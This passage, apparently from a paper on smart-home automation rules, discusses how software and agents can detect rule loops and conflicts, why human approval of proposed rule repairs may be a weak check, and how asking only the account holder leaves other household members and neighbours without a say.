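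| Order undetermined, repeated triggering, or action still running | How the platform times its actions | Passed on |

Householders have the knowledge needed to resolve conflicts and judge secrecy violations. Only they can decide whether fresh air tonight matters more than the rule that closes the window at ten, and only they know whether anyone else can open a particular spreadsheet. They shouldn't have to look for loops in a set of rules, because a checker can find them, and six of the 15 students in the EUDebug study misunderstood a loop even after the program had pointed it out. The software should either reject a rule that creates a loop or propose a repair and ask the householder about its effect on the home.

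SHACR requires a person to approve each repair, but its vacuum example shows that this approval may be a weak check. Someone who reads "add the condition that the vacuum is docked" has to remember why a docked vacuum matters to the front door. A description of the current behaviour, such as "At the moment, the door unlocks when the vacuum drives through the hall", is much easier to judge.

Even an agent that words its request for approval well may put it to only one person. A resident who approves a rule that photographs everybody at the door consents on behalf of the neighbours, the children and the other adults in the house. Cobb and colleagues found many rules that monitored such people, and an agent that asks only the account holder would have approval for all of those rules.
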